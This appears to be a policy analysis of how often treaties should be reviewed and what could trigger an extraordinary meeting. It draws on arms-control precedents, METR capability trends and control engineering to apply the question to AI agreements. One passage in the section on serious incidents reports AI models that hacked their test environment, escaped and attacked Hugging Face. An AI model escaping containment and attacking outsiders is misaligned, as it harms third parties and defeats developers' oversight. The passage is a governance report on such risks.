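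For its latest finding, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people (OPCW, 2026). The standard of proof was "reasonable grounds". The team is not a court and cannot make a final finding that a state has broken the convention.

Syria first cooperated with the team during this investigation, after Assad fled the country in December 2024. In May 2026 the new authorities said they had detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the old chemical weapons programme, according to Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026). The arrests were probably due mostly to the change of government. But the June decision had required the secretariat to preserve its evidence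 and pass it to UN investigators, so material from the earlier cases is available to prosecutors.

This case is about compliance more than technology. The nerve agent used in Salisbury raised a technical question because it was not on the convention's list of controlled chemicals, but the special session did not change the list.

### Nuclear safety after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011. The regular three-yearly review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety happened to open 24 days later. There the parties agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting in August 2012, more than 16 months away. Because they decided this at a meeting, no government had to collect support for a request, and the six-month deadline did not apply.

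The parties used much of that time to prepare. Three months before the meeting, each was to submit a national report on the lessons it had drawn from the accident, and 61 of the 75 did, according to the *Final Summary Report* (2012) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. They would have had less to discuss at an earlier meeting. They noted that a full analysis of the accident could take several years, as it had after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. National regulators had already ordered safety reassessments before the meeting, and the IAEA had held a ministerial meeting in June 2011 and endorsed an action plan that September.

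The extraordinary meeting ran from 27 to 31 August 2012. More than 600 people attended, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima lessons discussed* (2012). Delegates spent two days on six topics, including natural hazards, reactor design and emergency preparedness. Their main decision was to revise, by consensus, the guidance documents for national reports and review meetings. The new guidance encourages governments to refer to IAEA safety standards in their reports and makes their reviews of one another's reactors more transparent, but it does not require anyone to alter a reactor.

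Switzerland and Russia had each proposed amendments to the convention itself. At the meeting, the parties referred the proposals to a working group that would report to the next regular review meeting, in 2014.

Switzerland then submitted a formal amendment in December 2013. It would have required designers of nuclear plants to aim to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination beyond the site, and operators to apply the same aim when upgrading existing plants. At the 2014 review meeting, two thirds of the parties voting sent the amendment to a diplomatic conference, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) states that the parties agreed to proceed by consensus, although the convention allowed a vote. They concluded that consensus was impossible and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

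Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* describes the declaration as a non-binding pledge that fell short of the Swiss goal. The declaration calls only for "reasonably practicable or achievable" safety improvements at existing plants. Hans Wanner, Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, thought the resistance was mainly political, but also said that many countries feared the cost of upgrading old plants. Opponents also argued that an amendment would get stuck in national parliaments, The Japan Times (2015) reported. Rafael Grossi, who chaired the conference, warned that a split could leave two sets of rules, one for states that accepted the amendment and one for the rest.

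It took 17 months to change the guidance and nearly four years to produce a political declaration. Governments did agree to report on the declaration's principles at every later review meeting. The extraordinary meeting brought the discussion forward by about 19 months, but the scheduled meeting before it made the decision to convene it, and the scheduled meeting after it sent the Swiss amendment to a conference.

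### Biological weapons, 1994

The special conference of 1994 also originated in a scheduled review. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance, and in September 1991 its third review conference appointed a group of government experts to study whether one was technically possible. The parties also agreed on what was in effect a qualifying event for a single occasion. If a majority of them asked for a conference to examine the experts' report, the depositaries would convene one, and it would decide on further action.

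The experts held four sessions in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, both on-site and off-site. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, because almost all the equipment and materials for biological weapons also have legitimate uses. They also found that some measures, alone or together, might help distinguish permitted from forbidden work. The group adopted its report by consensus in September 1993.

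A majority then asked for the conference. According to the BWC Special Conference's *Draft Final Report* (1994), 61 parties attended a preparatory committee in April 1994, and 79 attended the conference itself from 19 to 30 September. The committee dealt mostly with organisation. The BWC Special Conference's *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (1994) reports that it cut the conference from three weeks to two, partly because of cost, and left questions of substance to the conference.

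At the meeting, held two years before the next regular review conference in 1996, the parties agreed to set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate measures for a legally binding protocol. The United States had wanted such a mandate and hoped to have a draft ready for the 1996 conference.

The negotiations went on until 2001. Whitehair and Brugger report that on 25 July the US delegation rejected the draft protocol and refused to support further talks on it, and the process collapsed. *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001), from a US government news service, gives the US objections that the protocol would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Other governments were holding out for concessions of their own, and the talks could well have stalled without the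 US rejection.

The scheduled review conference that December also failed. Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that on the last day the United States proposed ending the existing process for strengthening compliance. Delegates suspended the meeting for a year.

Governments have since returned to the subject through the regular cycle. A new working group on strengthening the convention is to report to the tenth review conference, due in 2027. By August 2026 the group had spent 50 working days on substantive issues and had 10 left (CBW Events, 2026). The draft report had reached its seventh revision by the end of that month (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026), and the group has a December deadline. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) states that the new group does not replace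 or change the 1994 mandate. The special conference's decision is formally still in force after 32 years, and the convention still has no verification system.

The 1994 conference succeeded in reaching a decision, but the decision did not solve the problem. The parties agreed to negotiate and left the hard choices about inspections and commercial secrets to the negotiators.

### Conventional forces in Europe, 2007

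Russia called the fourth meeting over a dispute that had lasted for years. The CFE Treaty set limits for two alliances, one of which had dissolved. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version with limits for each country. Russia ratified it, but NATO members refused until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the signing. Meanwhile NATO had admitted the three Baltic states, which were not parties and so had no treaty limits.

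In April 2007 President Vladimir Putin announced a moratorium on Russia's compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. On 28 May Russia requested an extraordinary conference, which opened in Vienna about two weeks later.

Russia came to the conference demanding that the Baltic states join the treaty, that NATO accept lower ceilings, that the special limits on forces in Russia's northern and southern border regions end, and that the adapted treaty be in operation by mid-2008. NATO governments offered to discuss Russia's concerns but held to their condition on Georgia and Moldova. Any amendment needed the approval of all 30 parties. The conference closed on 15 June without a joint final document.

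On 14 July, Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation, and the suspension took effect on 12 December. Russia stopped accepting inspections and exchanging data under the treaty. The treaty has a procedure for withdrawal but none for suspension, and NATO governments did not accept that Russia had a right to suspend. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended their own participation.

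The convening procedure worked as its drafters intended. A single government with an urgent complaint brought all the others together within about a fortnight, but this made no visible difference to the result. Putin had announced the moratorium a month before the request, so Russia may have regarded the conference partly as a step it had to take before suspending.

### June and November 2018 compared

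Two meetings under the Chemical Weapons Convention appear to provide a direct test of scheduled and event-triggered review. The fourth scheduled review conference met from 21 to 30 November 2018, five months after the special session. Nearly the same governments attended both meetings and had the same dispute about Syria. The special session made a major decision, while the review conference ended without an agreed final document.

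The parties had different aims at the two meetings. In June they voted on one proposal, which passed despite 24 opponents. In November they sought consensus on a text about everything the convention had done in five years, although the convention's rules also allowed them to vote. A committee met six times on a draft and provisionally agreed on many paragraphs, but could not settle the rest. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that Syria opposed any reference to the joint mechanism's findings. The chair, Agustín Vásquez Gómez of El Salvador, issued a summary in his own name.

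A third meeting, the parties' regular annual session on 19 and 20 November, helps to separate the effect of the decision rule from the effect of the trigger. It took place immediately before the review conference, and the main dispute was again attribution. Russia and China proposed a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out the June decision, and the parties rejected this by 82 votes to 30. They also defeated amendments from Russia and Iran that would have removed most of the money for attribution, and adopted the budget by 99 votes to 27. A scheduled meeting could therefore take contested decisions on attribution, provided that it voted.

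The same session stalled on its final report, which delegates wanted to adopt without a vote. The United States had asked for a footnote stating that some parties did not recognise Palestine as a state. The parties suspended the session over this and adopted the report nine days later, in a 14-minute meeting, once they had acceptable wording.

The other three cases fit this explanation reasonably well. In each, an event triggered the meeting and the parties sought general agreement. The nuclear safety parties got revised guidance but not a binding rule, the biological weapons parties got a mandate to negotiate, and the CFE parties got nothing.

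The trigger probably made the vote somewhat easier. A meeting that governments call over one event tends to have a short agenda, and a single proposal is easier to vote on than a long report. The agenda in June had only one item of substance, whereas a review conference has to cover the whole convention. But the link between triggers and simple votes is weak. The nuclear safety meeting of 2012 was called over one accident and still covered six topics, and the annual session of November 2018 voted on single proposals without any trigger.

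The June session also affected the November conference. Eight days before the special session, Hart (2018) warned in *Confrontation at the OPCW* that a majority vote would cause ill will and could lead some states to interfere with the organisation's normal work. Hart also doubted, wrongly, that enough parties would support a departure from consensus. The warning about ill will was more accurate. In October, a budget that included money for the June decision received 27 votes in the OPCW's Executive Council, one short of the 28 it needed, because governments that had opposed the decision now opposed paying for it. At the review conference, the sharpest disagreements were about attribution. Some of the failure in November may therefore have resulted from the success in June. It is hard to say how much, because Syria would have objected to the joint mechanism's findings in any case.

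The clear effect of the trigger was an earlier vote. Without the special session, the parties could have taken the same vote at the annual session in November, about five months later.

### Who asks for a meeting, and when

Even a better-matched pair of meetings would leave a selection problem, because governments usually ask for a special session when they already expect to win something there. The French-led group had 34 members before anyone sent a formal request, and the British draft had 31 sponsors before the session opened. The request needed 64 supporters, seven fewer than the number of votes that turned out to be enough to pass the decision. Collecting the signatures therefore came close to assembling the majority, although some of those 64 may have wanted a discussion without favouring the proposal.

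Scheduled conferences take place whether or not they have much support, so their failures are recorded. The NPT parties met in 2005, 2015 and 2022 because a review was due, and all three failures are on record. When governments consider a special session and decide that they lack support, there is usually no meeting and no failure to record. The same applies to requests that never reach the threshold for calling a meeting.

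The CFE conference also lacked this filter, since a single party could call it. The party that did so had no coalition behind its demands, and the conference failed much as a scheduled one might have. This is a single case, and the consent of all 30 parties would have been hard to get under any procedure. But it suggests that some of the apparent success of triggered meetings comes from the threshold for calling them. A fair comparison of success rates would require a list of all the events that could have justified a meeting, including those after which nobody asked for one.

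## How long does each design leave a technical change unanswered?

Governments choose which events to take to a special session, so success rates are a poor way to compare the two designs. Delays are easier to compare, because much of the delay can be calculated from a treaty's text.

The delay in responding to a technical change has four stages. First, someone has to notice the change and see that it matters to the agreement. The parties then wait for the next scheduled meeting or convene a special one. They negotiate, sometimes for years after the meeting ends. If they agree on a binding change to the agreement, it then has to enter into force.

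| Stage | Fixed cycle | Event-triggered review |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A delegation has to know of the change by the time the meeting opens | Someone has to establish that the event qualifies, or persuade enough parties to sign a request |
| Waiting or convening | Anything up to the full interval | The convening time |
| Negotiation | Some of it can take place in preparatory meetings | Little time to prepare, unless the sponsors already have a draft |
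| Entry into force | No effect | No effect |

A trigger therefore shortens the second stage, may lengthen the first and does little to shorten the other two. The later stages can be the longest. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety took nearly four years after Fukushima to reach even a non-binding declaration. Their amendment procedure includes two 90-day periods, which add up to six months even if every government agrees and ratifies at once, although the first can run while the parties wait to meet. A procedure for technical adjustment would cut the last two stages, but a treaty can include one with either scheduled or event-triggered review.

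### The wait in months

If reviews take place at a fixed interval T, and a technical change is equally likely to come at any point between two reviews, the change waits T/2 on average for the next review and T at most. The average wait is 30 months under a five-year cycle and six months under an annual one.

The average delay of T/2 for reviews held every T months assumes that delegates learn of the change immediately. If detection takes d months, a change that comes less than d months before a review will miss that review, and the average delay becomes d + T/2. For a triggered meeting, the delay is d + C, where C is the time needed to convene it. With equal detection times, the triggered meeting is faster on average whenever C is less than T/2.

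Detection may take longer under event-triggered review, since a formal trigger needs more proof than a delegate's speech does. But with a convening time of 28 days, as in the chemical weapons session of June 2018, the parties could spend 29 months longer establishing that an event qualifies and still meet no later, on average, than under a five-year cycle. If the scheduled meetings were annual, they could spend only about five months longer.

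The calculation also assumes that every review ends in a decision. Seven of the eleven NPT conferences ended without a consensus document. If each conference independently had a 4 in 11 chance of success, an average of 1.75 conferences would fail before one succeeded. That would add almost nine years to the initial 30 months, bringing the average to about 11 years. The assumption is crude, because the failures have come in runs and most had nothing to do with technology. Still, it suggests that failure to agree has delayed the NPT parties more than the review schedule has. A trigger would let them try again sooner, but would not make them more likely to agree.

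### The wait in doublings

The faster a technology changes, the more a 30-month delay matters. If a measure of capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a delay of L months.

For AI, the best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take, then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. It fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time and finds the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, that was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure reflects how hard the tasks are for people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster.

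Estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI models can finish doubles have become shorter. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days over its whole period of measurement, and 130.8 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. METR's staff published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the task length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that the leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

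The table shows how much task length grows during the average wait under three cycles, and during a 28-day convening time. The middle column uses four months, a round figure between the January and November estimates. The last column uses the long-run trend.

| Wait | D = 3.6 months | D = 4 months | D = 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year cycle (30 months) | 323-fold | 181-fold | 25-fold |
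| Three-year cycle (18 months) | 32-fold | 23-fold | 7-fold |
| One-year cycle (6 months) | 3.2-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Triggered meeting (28 days) | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |

A 181-fold increase would take a model from tasks of one week to tasks of about three and a half years. Half of all changes would wait longer than 30 months, and because growth compounds, these long waits raise the average increase well above 181-fold. Averaged over every possible arrival time in a five-year cycle, the increase is about 3,150-fold, and for a change that just misses a review it is about 33,000-fold. These last two figures are not sensible forecasts, since they require the trend to hold for five years and reach tasks that would take one person several centuries. They support a more modest conclusion, that the parties at one review have almost no basis for predicting what they will face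 at the next.

The figures for long waits are also very sensitive to the doubling time, D. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this does not matter here because the conversion uses only the doubling time. Changing D by 10% either side of four months moves the five-year figure from 181-fold to between 113-fold and 323-fold. The 28-day figure hardly moves, so a short lag has the further advantage that the parties do not need to know how fast the technology will change.

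### What task length leaves out

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score the results. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's own research. According to Faisal, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough, though the best model came close. A year earlier, all the models had been clearly below the standard.

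*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. For the response lag, the growth rate matters more than the level, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If negotiators care mainly about what AI does in ordinary workplaces, they should probably use a longer doubling time, which means waiting would do less harm. However, the evidence for slower growth covers only four months at one company.

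Multiplying task length by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

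The most important limitation for a treaty is that task length does not measure how outdated a rule is. A ban on letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons would not become obsolete however many times task length doubled, although it might become harder to verify. A rule that covers only models above a certain test score could be obsolete after two or three doublings. The naval powers of 1922 also used numerical thresholds when they defined warships by tonnage and gun size. The figures in the table are most relevant to agreements that rely on such thresholds.

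Two other figures from 2026 suggest that the pace is hard to predict. In January Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The leading model's time horizon was then about five hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR's estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours, though very uncertain (5 to 66 hours), and the forecast already looked much too conservative. The work-week figure that METR reported in November is near the top of Cotra's forecast range, though it comes from a revised set of tasks.

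The other figure concerns one company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's finding that the test scores of Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR thought AI itself had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. If negotiators had chosen a review interval in 2025 to suit that year's pace, it would already have been too long.

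### Why the interval cannot simply shrink

More frequent reviews would shorten the wait for an answer, but each one takes money and work, which together make up K. The money, which Canada and its co-sponsors estimated at $8.7 million for one NPT cycle, is probably the smaller part. Governments also have to write reports, agree on positions and send people who understand the subject, and the shortened NPT cycle left them less time for this in 2023.

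A simple model sets this cost against the cost of outdated rules. Suppose that the rules fit the technology perfectly just after a review, and that the cost of their being out of date then grows steadily at a rate a. After a time t it is running at at per year, so over a full interval it averages aT/2. Meetings cost K/T per year. The total is

K/T + aT/2

and it is lowest where the two terms are equal, at T = √(2K/a). Businesses use essentially the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

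Because of the square root, the best interval responds only weakly to the pace of change. If outdated rules become costly four times as fast, the parties should meet only twice as often. They are still worse off, because they pay twice as much for meetings and lose twice as much to outdated rules. If a five-year interval were best for one technology, annual reviews would be best only for a technology where a was 25 times as high.

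The weakest assumption is that the harm from outdated rules grows steadily. If it compounds instead, as METR's measure does, quadrupling the growth rate shortens the best interval by more than half but less than three quarters. Faster technology therefore still justifies a less than proportional increase in meetings. The formula also omits a practical minimum interval, since the parties cannot usefully review rules they have not had time to apply.

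### When states plan to renegotiate

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2003), Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, considers states that expect to gain from an agreement but learn how the gains will be divided only as it operates. She argues that the more uncertain they are at the start, the more reason they have to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate, because no state then risks being stuck permanently with a bad bargain.

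Noise, which Koremenos defines as variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, has the opposite effect. When there is a lot of it, the parties learn little from experience, so a planned renegotiation is worth less. The main case study is the NPT, which had an initial term of 25 years.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tested a related model on a random sample of agreements from four fields. States were more likely to choose a limited duration when they faced more uncertainty and disliked risk more, and less likely when renegotiating was expensive. The effects of uncertainty and renegotiation cost run in the same direction as those of a and K in the simple formula. Limited duration is also common. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) reports that the typical agreement in such a sample has an end date, as do just over half of the environmental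 agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones.

This evidence is useful but does not settle how often a technology agreement needs review. It concerns whether agreements expire, a stronger provision than review, and it describes what states chose, not how well those choices worked. In Koremenos's learning model, experience gradually resolves the uncertainty, so one renegotiation can be enough, but a technology that keeps changing produces new uncertainty as fast as the parties resolve the old. Noise also makes learning harder, because if AI accidents fell after an agreement, the parties would struggle to tell whether the agreement or better models were responsible.

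States also renegotiate without having planned to. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, studied treaties in which two countries protect each other's investors. They argue that governments renegotiate when they learn something new about the legal and political consequences of their commitments, and that they are most likely to learn this from an arbitration case against them. Few changes in a technology are as hard to overlook as such a case, which has a date and names the government as defendant.

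### A comparison from control engineering

The formula for the best interval assumes that the parties must fix their dates in advance. They could in principle do better by meeting only when the gap between the rules and the technology is large enough to justify a meeting. Control engineers face a similar choice when they design a device that keeps a machine on course. The device can correct the course at regular intervals, or only when the error passes a limit.

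Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, calculated the difference exactly for a simple case. A quantity x should stay at zero but is disturbed by a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk. Without control, the variance of x grows by one unit per unit of time. A periodic controller resets x to zero at a regular interval h. Between resets the variance rises from zero to h, so it averages h/2.

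An event-based controller resets x only when it reaches a distance d from zero in either direction. x takes d² units of time on average to get that far, and its long-run variance is d²/6. Åström and Bernhardsson set d² equal to h so that the event-based and periodic controllers act equally often. The event-based variance is then h/6, a third of the periodic variance, so the periodic controller would have to act three times as often to do as well. Conventional digital control, which applies a constant push between samples instead of an instant reset, has 4.7 times the event-based variance.

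For treaties, the result would mean that parties able to hold only two meetings a decade should hold them when needed rather than every five years. The principle seems right, but the factor of three should not be applied to treaties because they do not fit the model's assumptions.

The case for event-based control assumes that each correction is immediate and complete, but a review conference that ends without agreement corrects nothing. It also assumes that the disturbance has no trend. If a technology advanced at a perfectly steady rate, it would reach each new limit at equal intervals, and an event-based controller would act on a regular schedule. The advantage of waiting for events comes from unpredictability. METR's trend has been fairly regular, and a rule requiring a meeting after every two doublings would recently have produced one about every seven or eight months, which a calendar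 could have done almost as well. Unlike the calendar, though, the trigger would have adjusted by itself when the pace increased.

The model may understate the case for triggers in one respect. Åström and Bernhardsson found that triggers had a larger advantage in unstable systems, where errors tend to grow on their own, especially when corrections are rare. If AI is speeding up AI research, as METR suspects is happening at Anthropic, the gap between rules and technology could grow in the same way.

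Event-based control requires continuous observation of x, and this is the assumption that fits worst. Åström and Bernhardsson show that frequent checks work nearly as well if they come much more often than corrections. For AI, each check is slow, since METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. Coverage is probably a bigger problem. METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, and in the spring of 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It also considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had, so its measurements were least reliable for the most advanced systems.

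Much of the relevant activity also happens inside companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access, and METR could share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Treaty parties would presumably have less access than METR did, and some would be the governments of competing developers.

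*Sporadic control of first-order linear stochastic systems*, a later paper in the same line of work, points out that any real event-based controller also needs a minimum time between events. It compares two schemes with such a minimum and finds that they can still outperform periodic control. Treaty parties would need a similar minimum, because a technology that doubles every few months could otherwise trigger a second meeting before governments had acted on the first.

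### Gradual change that never produces an event

If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% a month, which compounds to the 181-fold increase in the table after 30 months. A trigger designed to detect sudden jumps could miss this growth entirely, because no single month's change would seem urgent. A trigger based on the total change since the last review would eventually fire, but someone would have to keep measuring that change, and the other parties would have to accept the result.

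Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this cumulative kind, called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." It is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic had apparently already crossed it. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

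In this case, the company had written the threshold itself and outside specialists had spent months examining the evidence, yet informed people still disagreed about whether the event had happened, and nobody could date it. Governments with opposing interests would find that judgment harder. A fixed cycle does not depend on it, so the wait for a meeting can never exceed the cycle length, T. If a treaty has only a trigger and the parties never agree that an event has occurred, the wait has no upper limit.

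## What should count as a qualifying event, and who may call the meeting?

Event-triggered review needs qualifying events that outsiders can recognise, preferably while there is still time to respond. The table compares five candidates.

| Qualifying event | Clarity | Earliness | Who sees it first | How someone could game or conceal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Medium; the harm is visible, but its cause and severity are open to argument | Late | The developer or the victim | A developer can keep quiet; others can stage an incident |
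| Measured capability | Medium; a score is a number with a margin of error | Fairly early, if tests come before release | The developer | Delay the test or choose a favourable one |
| Computing power | High | Early, before training ends | The developer and the data centre | Train more efficiently and stay below the threshold |
| Breakthrough outside the agreement | Low | Months ahead if it needs a new data centre, otherwise late | Intelligence agencies | Outsiders have no duty to report; parties can exaggerate |
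| Failure of verification | High for a refused inspection, low for a suspicious result | Depends on how often inspectors check | Inspectors | Cheat within the margin of error |

### Serious incidents

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a good test of whether incidents should trigger a review. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models instead hacked the systems around the test, broke out and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July.

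*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May, about seven weeks before the public heard of any attack, and let the evaluation continue. In this case, the victim was able to investigate and willing to publish. If a model escapes without harming an outsider, the developer may be the only one who knows.

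It was also unclear which rules applied to the breach. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law did not cover it. OpenAI then asked the state for a stronger law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. In Europe, Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that developers had to report this breach but might not have to report future ones. Constantin was less sure that the European rules covered even the model that OpenAI blamed. These are domestic reporting rules, but treaty drafters would have the same difficulty defining an incident before seeing one.

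*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares conditions for relaxing a cap on the computing power used in training. The conditions for calling a review would be similar. Finke finds that the more accurately a condition tracks the real risk, the harder it generally is for the parties to verify. The paper grades an absence of AI incidents as high on verifiability and medium on accuracy, though the verifiability grade looks too high after the Hugging Face incident.

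The agreement would also need a test of severity. Finke cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors. If any incident had qualified, the parties would have had grounds for a meeting about once a day. Finke also warns that someone who wants to keep restrictions in place could cause incidents deliberately. A government that wanted a meeting could do the same.

### Computing power

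Computing power is the easiest of the five to count, usually as the total number of arithmetic operations in training. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will need before it starts, and a data centre operator can estimate the total from the number of chips and the hours they run.

Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released during the year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish's explanation was that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish also said that relying on a 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ instead.

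A threshold ten times lower would help for a while, but it would again be too high if developers learned to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a short pseudonymous post, raises a more serious concern. Many proposed agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. If developers can train frontier models with less computing power than expected, smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. A reply points out that McCandlish was describing most Claude models, not all of them, so the largest may well have exceeded 10²⁶.

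### Measured capability

Test scores are closer to what governments worry about, but they rarely give a clear date for a qualifying event. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Companies get this information first, and outsiders would depend on disclosure or on evaluators with inside access.

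Public measures have problems too. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on this index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Both measures show that progress sped up, but the dates differ by six months and the sizes of the acceleration by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI also needed about two years of later results to detect the change.

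A fixed score would be a simpler trigger than a rate of progress but would still leave borderline cases. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. If an agreement had set its threshold at 155, nobody could have been sure whether that model had crossed it.

### The perplexity exchange

In late 2026 the two leading American developers argued publicly over which number to use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure that developers already use in their own research.

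Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Developers take this measurement after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

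On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested perplexity as a basis for shared limits on how far AI may exceed people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not say in their post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

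Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool and gave three reasons it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The figures behind those reasons appear in a Chinese-language summary, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

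Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the later o3 scored 149, again with roughly GPT-4o's loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

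Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. At almost no cost, a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models pursuing goals people did not intend.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that different ways of dividing text into tokens give different scores. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. The first has a loss of 2 per token and a perplexity of about 7.4, and the second a loss of 2.5 per token and a perplexity of about 12.2. The parties could remove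 this effect by measuring loss per character, but they would still have to agree on the test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

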